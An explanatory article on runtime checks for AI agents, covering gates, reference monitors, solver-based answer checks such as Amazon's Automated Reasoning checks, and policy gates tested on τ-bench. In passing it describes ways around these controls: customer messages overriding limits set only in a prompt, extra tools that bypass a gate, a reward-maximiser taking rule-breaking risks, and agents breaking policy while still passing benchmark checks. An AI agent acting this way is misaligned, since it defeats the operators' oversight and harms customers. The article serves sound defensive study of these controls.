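# Runtime checks on AI systems: constraints, consistency and audit logs

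## What a runtime check is and what it can show

A runtime check tests a computer system while it operates, rather than before its release. On an AI system, the check may cover an answer before a customer reads it, an action before it takes effect, or the record of a whole session after the session has ended. Computer scientists call the field runtime verification, and it is much older than language models. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) limits the field's aim to establishing whether one run of a system satisfies or violates a given property.

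A runtime check gives a weaker result than model checking, which examines every run that a mathematical model of the system allows. A clean result from a runtime check covers only the runs it observed. But model checking requires someone to build the mathematical model first, and nobody has a usable one for a large language model that works on a live database. Engineers can apply a runtime check to a black box because it needs only the system's actual behaviour.

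### A refund agent and the places to check it

Many AI products combine a language model with several other parts. An imaginary airline, for example, has an AI agent that handles refunds. A document retriever finds the passages of the refund policy that are relevant to a customer's message. A language model reads the message and the passages, drafts a reply and proposes an action. A tool caller, which is ordinary program code, carries out the action. A booking database holds the tickets, prices and payments. Under the policy, customers get a full refund if they cancel within 24 hours of purchase and pay an €80 fee if they cancel later. A customer who bought a €420 ticket three days ago now wants to cancel, so the correct refund is €340.

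Checks can attach to this agent at five places. A check on the answer compares the drafted reply, such as a promise of €420, with the policy. A check between the model and the tool caller, called a gate, tests the proposed refund request before any money moves. A check on the sequence of calls can catch violations that no single call reveals, such as two €340 refunds for the same ticket that each fit the policy but together break it. A check on agreement between parts compares, for example, the reply with the tool call. If one contains €420 and the other €340, the check can establish that at least one is wrong without using the correct figure. Finally, an auditor can check the log weeks later by comparing the recorded refunds with the bank's payments. This comparison is reliable only if nobody has altered the log, and techniques such as hash chains can reveal alterations.

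Existing software is worst at checking sequences of actions, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026). Common authorisation programs judge one request at a time and don't track what happened earlier in the session. An agent can therefore retrieve a sensitive document, summarise it and send the summary to an outsider, with permission for every step. Tallam divides an agent's loop into seven points, a finer division than in the refund example: the plan, the retrieval of context, the choice of tool, the arguments, the commit, the tool's response and the sealing of the audit record. The call leaves the system at the commit. Refusing it before then has no effect outside the system, but after the commit in the refund example, someone would have to recover the money.

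Three kinds of check cover all these places. A constraint is an explicit rule that an output, action or sequence must satisfy. A specification is a set of constraints that a program can evaluate. A consistency check tests whether two outputs or two parts agree. A log audit examines the trace, which is the ordered record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and results in a run.

When a check runs limits what it can prevent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, of which 15 check a plan before execution, 8 check during execution and 6 check afterwards. A check before execution can stop harm before it starts, but it needs a complete plan, and many agents plan as they go. A check during execution works for those agents, but it cannot cover steps that the agent has not yet generated. A check after execution cannot prevent anything in the run it examines.

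When a check finds a violation, the system can block the action, switch to a fallback (simpler behaviour, such as handing the customer to a clerk) or only record the event. Tallam's design adds other options, including rewriting the arguments of a call and undoing an action that has already happened. Leucker and Schallhart kept detection strictly separate from intervention, but Dantas and colleagues point out that papers on agents use "runtime monitoring" both for systems that report a violation and for systems that stop it.

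### Verdicts, and checks that break

Some rules can't be judged true or false until late in a run, and some never can. Leucker and Schallhart therefore wanted the monitor, the program that reads the trace, to return true, false or inconclusive. Consider the rule that the agent must confirm a customer's identity before it pays a refund. Once the agent has confirmed the identity with no refund paid, the rule is true for the rest of the run. The rule against refunding a ticket twice becomes false if the agent pays a second refund. Until then it stays inconclusive while the run continues, because the next action may break it, so a dashboard that shows it as "passed" halfway through overstates the evidence.

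A check may also fail to produce a result because a system it depends on fails. Suppose the refund gate needs the purchase date from the booking database, and the database times out. A gate that fails open lets the refund through, while one that fails closed holds it. The two behave identically when everything works, so a buyer can't tell from an ordinary demonstration which one the airline has.

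Tallam's architecture fails closed by default. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), another single-author design proposal, covers the case where the missing part is a person. In its worked example, a purchasing agent must hold any order of €50,000 or more for a human manager, and the system denies the order if no manager rules on it within 600 seconds. Approving unanswered orders instead would disable the rule when managers are busiest and have the least time to review them.

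When the gate fails closed, every database outage also stops refunds, which gives staff a reason to disable the gate. An airline might sensibly let a check on the tone of a reply fail open while making the payment gate fail closed.

### From a format check to a solver

The simplest constraint concerns form alone. Developers often have a language model write its tool calls in JSON, a text format made up of named fields, and supply a schema that lists the fields and the values each may hold. Some systems enforce the schema during generation, by ruling out at each step any piece of text that would break it. The refund agent's schema might require a six-character booking code, an amount of zero or more, a currency from a fixed list and a reason from another. This record passes:

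```json
{"booking": "QX4T7L", "amount": 420.00,
 "currency": "EUR", "reason": "customer_cancellation"}
```

The amount should be 340.00, but the schema cannot exclude 420.00 because it is also a valid number. Format checks are useful because a malformed record might crash the tool caller, but passing one is no evidence that the content is correct.

A stricter rule, that no refund may exceed the ticket price, would let the same record through. To catch the error, the gate has to calculate the refund under the policy (price minus €80 once 24 hours have passed since purchase), so it needs the price and the purchase date. If the gate reads the date from the booking database, it can catch the error when the model has misread the date, but if it takes the date from the model's own summary of the conversation, it will repeat the mistake and approve the refund.

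Ordinary code can handle a few such rules. For a large set of interdependent rules, engineers may use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, by Barrett and Tinelli, describes the underlying problem as deciding whether a logical formula can be true given some background theory, such as arithmetic. In practice, the solver searches for values that make every statement in a set true at once. It returns such values, reports that none exist, or, on some hard formulas, stops without an answer.

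Write *p* for the ticket price, *r* for the refund, *h* for the hours since purchase and *d* for the hours until departure. Suppose that the airline's documents contain these two rules:

- If *h* ≤ 24, then *r* = *p*. (Early cancellations get everything back.)
- If *d* ≤ 48, then *r* = 0. (Last-minute cancellations get nothing.)

The solver reports that the rules are compatible on their own, because many tickets trigger only one of them. If we add the facts of a customer who bought a €420 ticket this morning for a flight tomorrow (*p* = 420, *h* = 5, *d* = 20), the refund would have to be both 420 and 0, so the solver reports a contradiction.

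The same solver can test an answer. To show that an answer follows from the rules, a checker adds the answer's negation to the rules and facts. If nothing satisfies the combination, the answer must hold. For the customer with the three-day-old ticket and the €80 fee, adding *r* ≠ 340 leads to a contradiction, so €340 is right. The method fails for the customer who flies tomorrow, because the rules and facts already contradict each other and a careless checker would certify any refund. A sound checker first tests the rules and facts for consistency. Even then, it can't detect an error in translating the English policy into logic, because the solver works only on the formulas it receives.

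### The reference monitor

Besanson uses a simple calculation to argue against relying on training, instead of a gate, to make a model keep the rules. Suppose a risky action earns *G* when it goes well and incurs a penalty *M* when it breaks the rule, which happens with probability *ε*. A system that maximises its expected reward will still choose the risky action over doing nothing whenever *ε* is below *G*/(*G* + *M*). With a gain of €10 and a penalty of €9,990, it will take any risk below one in a thousand, and a larger penalty only lowers that threshold. The arithmetic is right, but a gate that cannot tell in advance which attempts will go wrong can prevent violations only by refusing the risky action every time, including the great majority of times when it would have done no harm.

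How far anyone can rely on a gate depends on how it is built, and the classical standard for that comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). The US Air Force needed computers that people with different security clearances could share. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account and the ability to write programs. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do.

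In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) set three conditions for a reference validation mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, which Anderson equated with being capable of proof.

The HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, a commercial system of the day, did not meet them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even when acting on a user's behalf. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

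The refund agent can go wrong in similar ways. A customer can tamper with a refund limit that exists only in the model's instructions, because the customer's message enters the same model and may override the limit. A second tool that runs arbitrary database commands lets the agent bypass the gate. If the gate is another language model that judges whether a refund looks right, nobody can analyse it completely. Besanson calls such checks structurally suspect because they share the unpredictability they are supposed to limit.

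Besanson also restates Anderson's conditions for agents but changes the third. Anderson wanted a checker small enough to verify, while Besanson requires a trace that a program can compare with the specification. The comparison can show that the checks ran at the right points and that the system responded as specified. This condition is weaker than Anderson's, because a trace can match the specification even if the checker's verdicts were wrong.

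Even a perfect reference monitor can only check whether an action is permitted. The agent has permission to issue refunds, so the €420 refund is authorised even though the amount is wrong.

### Counting a check's mistakes

A check can approve a wrong answer or reject a right one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose the airline's staff work out the correct responses to 100 messages by hand, then compare them with the agent's answers and the check's verdicts. The table shows invented results.

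| | Answer correct | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check approves | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Check rejects | 19 | 21 | 40 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The 3 wrong answers that the check approves are false approvals. The precision of approvals is the share of approved answers that really are correct: 57 of 60, or 95%. The recall of approvals is the share of correct answers that the check approves: 57 of 76, or 75%. Without the check, 76% of the answers that customers received would have been right. With it the figure is 95%, and the airline pays for the improvement with 19 good answers that it withholds or passes to a clerk. (Besanson counts a rejection as the positive result, so a false approval appears there as a false negative.)

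Neither precision nor recall means much alone. A check that approves everything has 100% recall, and a check that approves only one safe answer has 100% precision. Precision also depends on the agent. If the same check is used on a worse agent, which gets 400 answers right and 600 wrong, it still approves three-quarters of the right answers (300) and an eighth of the wrong ones (75), but its precision falls to 80%.

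Small tests can also make a check look better than it is. Even if the check had rejected all 24 wrong answers in the table, the airline could not conclude that it catches every wrong answer, because a check that lets through one in ten would still reject all 24 about 8% of the time. Sampling ordinary messages is even weaker evidence that a check will stop people who search for its gaps. Anderson made a related point about "tiger teams", groups that attack a system to test it. If such a team fails to break in, the security of the system remains unknown.

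Every runtime check has four parts: what it examines, the standard it applies, the mechanism that carries it out, and the response when it fails. The refund gate examines the amount in the proposed call. The standard is the amount calculated under the policy from the price and purchase date in the booking database. A few lines of code in front of the tool caller compare the two amounts. If the proposed amount is wrong or the database does not respond, the refund stops and a clerk takes over.

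## Checking a chatbot's answer against a written policy: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells Automated Reasoning checks, which use a solver at runtime to compare a chatbot's answers with a written policy. An airline, for example, could upload its refund terms. Language models translate the terms and each answer into logic, and the solver works out whether the answer follows from the terms. AWS put the checks on general sale in August 2025 as part of Bedrock Guardrails, its collection of filters for language models. In the launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" and "provable assurance".

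An, Bayless and colleagues describe how the system works and report tests of it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. All but one of them worked at AWS. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted an earlier version of the paper under the same title in November 2025.

### From a policy document to rules

The first component splits the policy document into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that it can express in logic and writes them as variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers. If the output contains a syntax error, the model receives the error message and tries again.

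The software then merges the results by deciding which variables from different passages refer to the same thing. It compares the variables' meanings numerically, combines those with similar meanings and renames those that share a name but differ in meaning. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

Customers can choose to vet the rules before using them. An automatic checker flags unused variables and contradictory rules. People who can't read SMT-LIB can inspect the rules in stiff "if ... then ..." English. Fixed templates produce this English, so no language model can distort the rules at this step. AWS's product documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, also describes a fidelity report, which scores how fully and accurately the rules cover the document and links each rule to the sentences it came from.

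Customers can also test the rules with questions and answers whose correct verdict they know. If a test fails, either the rules or the translation of the test answer into logic may be wrong. To help find out which, the solver can generate test cases directly from the rules. Those cases are already in logic and need no translation, so if a person disagrees with the result, the rules must be wrong.

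### From an answer to a verdict

Each time the chatbot answers, the second component has three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. For the answer "You bought your €420 ticket three days ago, so you will get €340 back", the premises are a price of 420 and 72 hours since purchase, and the conclusion is a refund of 340.

Two models may write different formulas that mean the same thing, so the solver compares the translations by meaning. Each pair of premises *P* and conclusion *C* gets a confidence score, the share of translations that imply "if *P*, then *C*". A translation that makes *P* impossible doesn't count, because it would imply "if *P*, then *C*" for any *C*. By default, all three translations must agree. If one model reaches the opposite conclusion from the other two, the system returns two pairs, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3,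 and neither meets the default requirement.

The solver then tests each surviving pair against the policy rules, *M*. The system returns the first verdict in this list whose condition holds. The examples use the imaginary airline's refund policy.

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long | A reply with hundreds of linked claims |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few translations agree | "They can get it back." |
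| NoTranslations | The policy's variables cannot express the text | "Boarding is at gate 12." |
| Impossible | *M* implies not-*P* | "You cancelled before you bought the ticket, so you get €420." |
| Invalid | *M* and *P* together imply not-*C* | "You paid €420 three days ago, so you get €420." |
| Valid | *M* and *P* together imply *C* | "You paid €420 three days ago, so you get €340." |
| Satisfiable | *M* and *P* imply neither *C* nor not-*C* | "You paid €420, so you get €340." |

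The last example is Satisfiable because the refund depends on when the customer bought the ticket, which the answer leaves out. The test for Impossible comes before the test for Valid so that contradictions like the earlier one between the two refund rules can't produce approvals.

Only a finding of Valid counts as approval. The product works in what AWS calls detect mode, which means it returns its findings but does not act on them. The customer's own program decides whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information. The check adds an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds.

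A Valid verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. In the documentation's example, a student writes "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the statement may come back Valid. The check also doesn't protect against prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate the model.

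### The park ticket

An and colleagues work through an example with a park's admission policy. Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but every discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission with credits, which are worth $1 each at the gate and sold in bundles of five for $3. Using credits caps the visitor's discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends.

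A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that it isn't.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the $10 fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of credits | $0 | $9 |
| Remainder in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Total spent before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
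| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The visitor is 35 cents short without credits, but can get in with six cents to spare by using three bundles of them. No other number of bundles works, because two leave the total at about $37.54 and four would cover more than half of the admission.

The three translations agree on the premises (a senior, the low season, $35.40) and on the conclusion (no entry). The solver finds one scenario in which the conclusion is true and another in which it is false, so the verdict is Satisfiable, and the system returns both scenarios as feedback. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the same answer directly, both models calculated $35.75, dismissed the credits because using them lowers the discount, and approved the answer.

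In ordinary English, the chatbot's answer is wrong, because a visitor who buys the credits can get in. The verdict is Satisfiable rather than Invalid because the translation treats the purchase of credits as an unknown fact instead of a choice the visitor can make. A program that sends only Valid answers would still withhold this one.

### The main test

For the main test, An and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents, many with answers that hold only under stated conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and assembled 186 that the check should not approve. Of these, 112 contradicted the document, 56 left out a necessary condition, 4 combined contradictory claims and 14 responded to questions the document could not answer. They made most of the wrong answers by editing correct ones, for example by deleting a condition or changing a yes to a no. Nobody vetted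 the rules. Because language models can translate the same text differently on different runs, the researchers ran all 563 items three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

| | Answer correct | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 169 | 10 | 179 |
| Any other result | 962 | 548 | 1,510 |
| Total | 1,131 | 558 | 1,689 |

Of the 179 approvals, 169 were right, a precision of 94.4%. But 1,131 answers should have been approved, so recall was only 14.9%. Overall, 42.4% of decisions were right, compared with 67% for a program that approved every answer.

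The researchers' headline figure is 99.4% "soundness". In logic, a sound method never proves anything false, but the researchers use the word for the share of all decisions that were not false approvals (1 − 10/1,689). Those decisions include every answer the check refused to approve, so a check that never approves anything scores 100%.

An and colleagues chose this measure over precision because their customers, whose chatbots may handle thousands of conversations a day, wanted to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. Precision doesn't measure that, because it counts only the approvals. The researchers acknowledge that their measure rewards a check for abstaining, so they also report recall. But the person who reads an approved answer needs precision. A passenger who has been told that the airline will refund a ticket doesn't benefit from the thousands of other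 answers that the check withheld.

In this test, the check's accuracy was 42.4%, and it detected 14.9% of the correct responses. AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", but only soundness exceeded 99%, and that is not what the phrase ordinarily means. AWS repeated the claim in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). AWS does not define the figure or name the test behind it in either that notice or the launch notice.

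An and colleagues point out that errors researchers create by editing answers may be easier or harder to catch than the errors real chatbots make. They have not published the adapted dataset, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Each item was run three times, and those runs are not independent, so the ten false approvals may come from as few as four items.

### How the share of wrong answers changes the result

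A third of the answers in the test were wrong, and a working chatbot may do much better or worse than that. The check's two error rates allow a rough calculation for other cases. It approved 1.8% of wrong answers (10 of 558) and 14.9% of correct ones. If *w* is the share of incoming answers that are wrong, then the share of Valid verdicts that are wrong is

0.018*w* / (0.018*w* + 0.149(1 − *w*)).

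About 0.6% of the Valid verdicts would be wrong for a chatbot that gets 5% of its answers wrong, and about 11% for one that gets half of them wrong. This assumes that the check's error rates are the same for both chatbots, although the better one may make mistakes that are harder to catch.

Suppose the good chatbot gives 10,000 answers. The check would approve about 1,420 of the 9,500 correct ones and 9 of the 500 wrong ones. The other 8,571 or so would need rewriting or attention from a member of staff, even though most of them would be correct.

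Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If 5% of its answers were wrong, soundness would rise to 99.9% without any change in the check. If only 1% were wrong, a program that approved every answer would score 99% and meet the target that An and colleagues set for their system.

### Rival methods and repeated translation

The same test covered about a dozen other configurations. In the simplest, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) reads the policy and the answer and gives a verdict, either alone or as a panel of three that must agree. SelfCheckGPT has a model produce several responses and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the model made something up. LINC is closer to Amazon's method. It has one model translate the text into logic several times, runs a theorem prover on each translation and takes a majority vote on the results.

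| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Precision | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's check, three of three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's check, two of three agree | 14 | 191 | 93.2% | 99.2% |
| Amazon's check, one translation | 27 | 317 | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Three model judges, all agree | 30 | 366 | 92.4% | 98.2% |
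| One model judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 92.7% | 97.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 89.2% | 93.0% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 98.7% | 99.9% |

LINC made the fewest false approvals, but it failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, compared with 5 for Amazon's check.

The panel of judges approved three times as many wrong answers as Amazon's check, but also more than twice as many correct ones, so its approvals were almost as reliable. Precision was 94.4% for Amazon's check and 92.4% for the panel, a gap smaller than the sampling error on so few false approvals. Amazon's check looks much better on soundness mainly because it approves fewer answers. It also returns the formulas and rules behind each Valid verdict, an advantage the table doesn't show, and an auditor can check these with another prover. A model judge gives only its own explanation, which was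 fluent but wrong in the park example.

SelfCheckGPT had the highest accuracy, at 83.8%. Whether an airline should prefer it depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, switching from SelfCheckGPT to Amazon's check would stop about 97 more wrong answers in every 10,000 but withhold about 6,800 more correct ones, or about 70 for each extra error stopped. That may be worthwhile if the error is a false promise of an interest-free loan, but may not be if it is a mistake about baggage sizes.

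Much of the system's caution comes from requiring repeated translations to agree. With a single translation, the check approved 27 wrong answers and 317 correct ones. Requiring three translations to agree cut the false approvals by 63%, but it also cut the correct approvals by 47%. Agreement therefore helps separate good translations from bad ones, but only roughly. Three models can also make the same mistake, and the wrong translation then receives full confidence.

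### Vetting the rules

An and colleagues also ran a small study of what human revision adds. They had the system formalise the refund policy of the airline Ryanair, then compared the raw rules with a version that a person had revised. The test contained 44 correct and 18 incorrect items, drawn from the policy itself, from a language model and from three people.

With the raw rules, the check approved 11 of the correct items and 2 of the incorrect ones, a false approval rate of 11%. (The paper reports 8.7%, which doesn't match its own counts.) With the revised rules, it approved 20 correct items and no incorrect ones, so recall rose from 25% to 45.5%.

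The revision took several hours, much of it spent on exceptions. The policy begins by denying refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Later it grants refunds in special cases, including to passengers whom the airline refused to board. The software had turned both statements into rules without exceptions, so the rules contradicted each other for anyone denied boarding. When the test included such a passenger, the system returned the verdict Impossible and identified the two conflicting rules.

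Other problems lay in the policy's own wording. It says that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, but does not make clear whether this applies to passengers who still took the flight. Better translation cannot settle that question, so someone at the airline has to decide.

The revised rules approved none of the 18 incorrect items, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If they still let through one wrong answer in nine, as the raw rules did, they would approve none of 18 about 12% of the time. The researchers held back only about a third of the tests during the revision, so the rules may fit the rest better than they would fit new items. AWS has since made revision easier with the tools it announced in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), where it also tells customers that the quality of the results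 depends on how well they define the policy.

### Revising rejected answers

Low recall matters less if the chatbot can repair the answers that the check rejects. When the verdict is Satisfiable, for instance, the feedback contains one scenario in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong. A language model can compare the two scenarios and add the missing condition to the answer.

An and colleagues tested this on policies from six businesses, using rules that people had vetted. The share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. Within five rounds, 83% of answers first judged Invalid and 69% of those first judged Satisfiable became Valid, but only 25% of those with an ambiguous translation did, and none of those first judged Impossible. In the ambiguous cases, the problem was often in the policy's variables, which rewriting the answer can't fix.

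The increase from 9% to 46% counts the check's own verdicts, so it doesn't show how many of the revised answers were correct. Each rewrite also gives the model another chance to get a Valid verdict through a gap in the rules. A second experiment, on the ConditionalQA items, did use outside judges. Ten rounds raised the share of Valid answers from 10.5% to 23.6%, and a panel of three model judges then assessed the final answers. The panel's scores imply that it rejected about 43% of the answers Amazon's check had approved. Such panels rejected about two-thirds of the correct answers in the main test, so the 43% isn't an error rate, but the quality of the revised answers remains uncertain.

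More reassuringly, in the same experiment Amazon's check ended up approving an answer to only one of the 14 questions that the documents could not answer. When the panel of judges supplied the verdicts and feedback instead, it approved answers to 9, and three other methods approved answers to all 14.

### A correct proof from a wrong rule

Suppose the language model that reads the airline's policy translates "within 24 hours of purchase" as *h* ≤ 240 instead of *h* ≤ 24. Under the resulting rules, the customer with the three-day-old ticket should get the full €420. If the chatbot promises €420, the verdict is Valid even if the three translators and the solver make no errors. A second solver would confirm the proof because it would be using the same wrong rule.

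Translating the answer three times doesn't protect against a wrong rule, because all three translations are checked against that same rule. The "provable assurance" covers the step from formulas to verdict. Language models do the two earlier steps, translating the policy into rules and the answer into claims, and no proof covers those. The same gap exists wherever a language model writes a solver's input. *VeriCoT* (2025), for example, describes a system that translates each step of a model's written reasoning into logic and has a solver test whether that step follows from the earlier ones.

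A false assurance of this kind can be worse than no check, because staff who know that a chatbot can be wrong may verify its answers, but they have less reason to verify one that comes with a mathematical proof.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, studied mistranslations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. Four of them also worked on Amazon's check. They define such a mistranslation as one that runs and gives the same verdict as a reference translation but is not logically equivalent to it. Swapping "greater than" for "less than" often has this effect, because both versions may be satisfiable. They prove that when the verdicts match, a test that uses only the verdict can do no better than chance at separating faulty translations from sound ones, because it must give identical verdicts identical scores. A useful test therefore has to use the original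 text as well as the formula.

### Testing the translation

One popular test, round-trip translation, needs no reference translation. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English without seeing the original, and translates that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests this method on 227 rules from the Texas codes on transport and on parks and wildlife, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

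At first the two formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the legal code. When they disagreed, a language model diagnosed which of the three steps had gone wrong, and the system redid that step. After up to three repairs, agreement rose to 79% to 86%. GPT-5.2 was bad at diagnosis and nearly always picked the first step. When Claude diagnosed the errors in GPT-5.2's translations, agreement reached 91% on the transport rules and 95% on the wildlife rules.

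A rule can be mistranslated even when its formulas agree. The researchers had a separate model compare each original rule with its back-translation. Across all their experiments, it flagged a change in meaning in about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed and 29% of those whose formulas didn't. The model is unreliable on legal text, so these figures are rough, but agreement seems to reduce the risk of a mistranslation by less than half.

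This weakness arises because the back-translation works only from the first formula. If the first translation drops an exception, an accurate back-translation will also lack it, and so will an accurate translation of that text into a second formula. The two formulas will then agree despite the error. The comparison directly tests only the second and third translations. A mismatch casts doubt on the first mainly because rules that are hard to translate once tend to be hard to translate again.

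*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) provides direct evidence of the problem. Clark and Katz planted a single error, such as a reversed implication or a missing negation, in each of thousands of correct translations. A round-trip test rejected only 22% of the damaged formulas in one set of problems and 16% in another. They used small models, with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models might make fewer mistakes of their own, but better translation wouldn't remove the structural weakness.

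Singh and colleagues instead trained a language model to judge translations. For each training example, a solver compared a candidate formula with the reference, which gave a reliable label without human work. The trained verifier reads the original problem and the formula, without a reference, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The researchers measured the probability that it scores a sound translation higher than a faulty one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On 950 translations by language models, the verifier reached 0.961, compared with 0.863 for counting how many of five translations agreed. On a different set of 488 translations, a version of the verifier reached 0.950, compared with 0.578 for round-trip translation.

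These results are good, but they don't restore the lost guarantee. The verifier's score fell to 0.830 and 0.642 on two sets of problems in unfamiliar logical styles. It also learned to match the reference translation, which may differ from how a reader would understand the text. On a set of disputed cases, where a panel of language models voted on the intended meaning, an ordinary model judge predicted the vote better than the verifier did (0.778 against 0.679). *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of solver-based certification, argues that soundness is only probabilistic once the final judge is a learned model.

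Clark and Katz check formulas without a language model. Their program parses each English sentence with a grammar that linguists wrote by hand and derives every reading the grammar allows. A solver then looks for a reading equivalent to the formula under test. If the program can't analyse the sentence fully, it abstains. They used it to screen the formulas given to a logical reasoner on three standard sets of puzzles, and every answer the system gave was correct. Coverage was again limited, at 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions in the three sets, because the system doesn't answer a problem that contains even one uncertified sentence.

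Those puzzles use short, regular sentences, unlike refund policies. Even for the puzzle sentences, the grammar sometimes allowed a reading that few people would choose. For example, it allowed "Some A is not P" to mean that no A is P, and the program certified formulas using that reading.

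## Checking each action before it runs: airline and retail service agents

Amazon's check examines what a chatbot tells a customer, but an agent that can also cancel bookings and issue refunds needs a check on its actions. In 2026, two research groups added such checks to customer-service agents and tested them on almost the same tasks. One group used a few short programs, and the share of tasks the agent completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The other used a language model, and the agent completed almost no tasks both correctly and within the rules.

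### The simulated airline

The tasks come from τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two imaginary businesses, an online retailer and an airline. Each has a database, a set of tools that read or change it, and a written policy that the agent receives in its instructions. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees.

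When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced. It also checks that the agent's replies contain any figures the customer needed. The agent passes only if both are right. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the designers wrote each so that the policy allows only one correct final database. No person or model has to judge the result, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break the policy and still pass. For example, if it returns an item without the customer's explicit confirmation, the final database is the same as if it had asked.

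A service agent has to get the same job right many times, so the benchmark also reports pass^k, the probability that *k* separate attempts at a task all succeed. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. An agent that succeeds in three of five attempts scores 60% for *k* = 1, 30% for *k* = 2 and 0% for *k* = 5. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, averaged 61% on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

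*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company's support desk, where the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode. The agent must talk the customer through the repair. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks, 18 percentage points fewer than when it controlled the phone itself. A check on the agent's tool calls would not cover the steps the customer takes on the agent's advice.

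Barres and colleagues also measured how reliable the simulated customers are. Annotators found customer mistakes in 47 of 100 airline conversations. Thirteen of those mistakes made the task impossible, so even a perfect agent would fail some airline tasks.

### Forbidden changes that produce no error

The tools enforce some of the policy's rules. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules exist only in the policy document. For example, the airline's cancellation tool checks only that the reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids the cancellation. The agent receives no error and may tell the customer that everything is settled.

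In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) call such tools policy-permissive. When they ran GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks, 78% of its failures left the database wrong without any tool returning an error. Rerunning the agent would not help an airline with these failures, because the record does not show which runs failed.

The airline tasks depend on the written rules much more than the retail tasks do. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense. A check that enforces written rules could therefore help more on the airline tasks.

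### Gates written in code

Reddy and colleagues placed gates between the agent and its tools. They define a gate as a function of three inputs:

*g*(tool, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}.

A gate changes nothing in the database and calls no language model, so the same request and the same database always produce the same verdict. The researchers used four gates:

- The cancellation gate blocks a cancellation unless the fare, the booking time, the insurance and any flights already flown make it permissible.
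- The baggage gate blocks updates that charge the wrong amount for bags or remove bags against the policy.
- The passenger gate blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- The reading gate blocks changes to a record that the agent has not looked up during the session.

The reading gate doesn't quite fit the definition because, like other rules about the order of actions, it needs a record of the agent's earlier calls.

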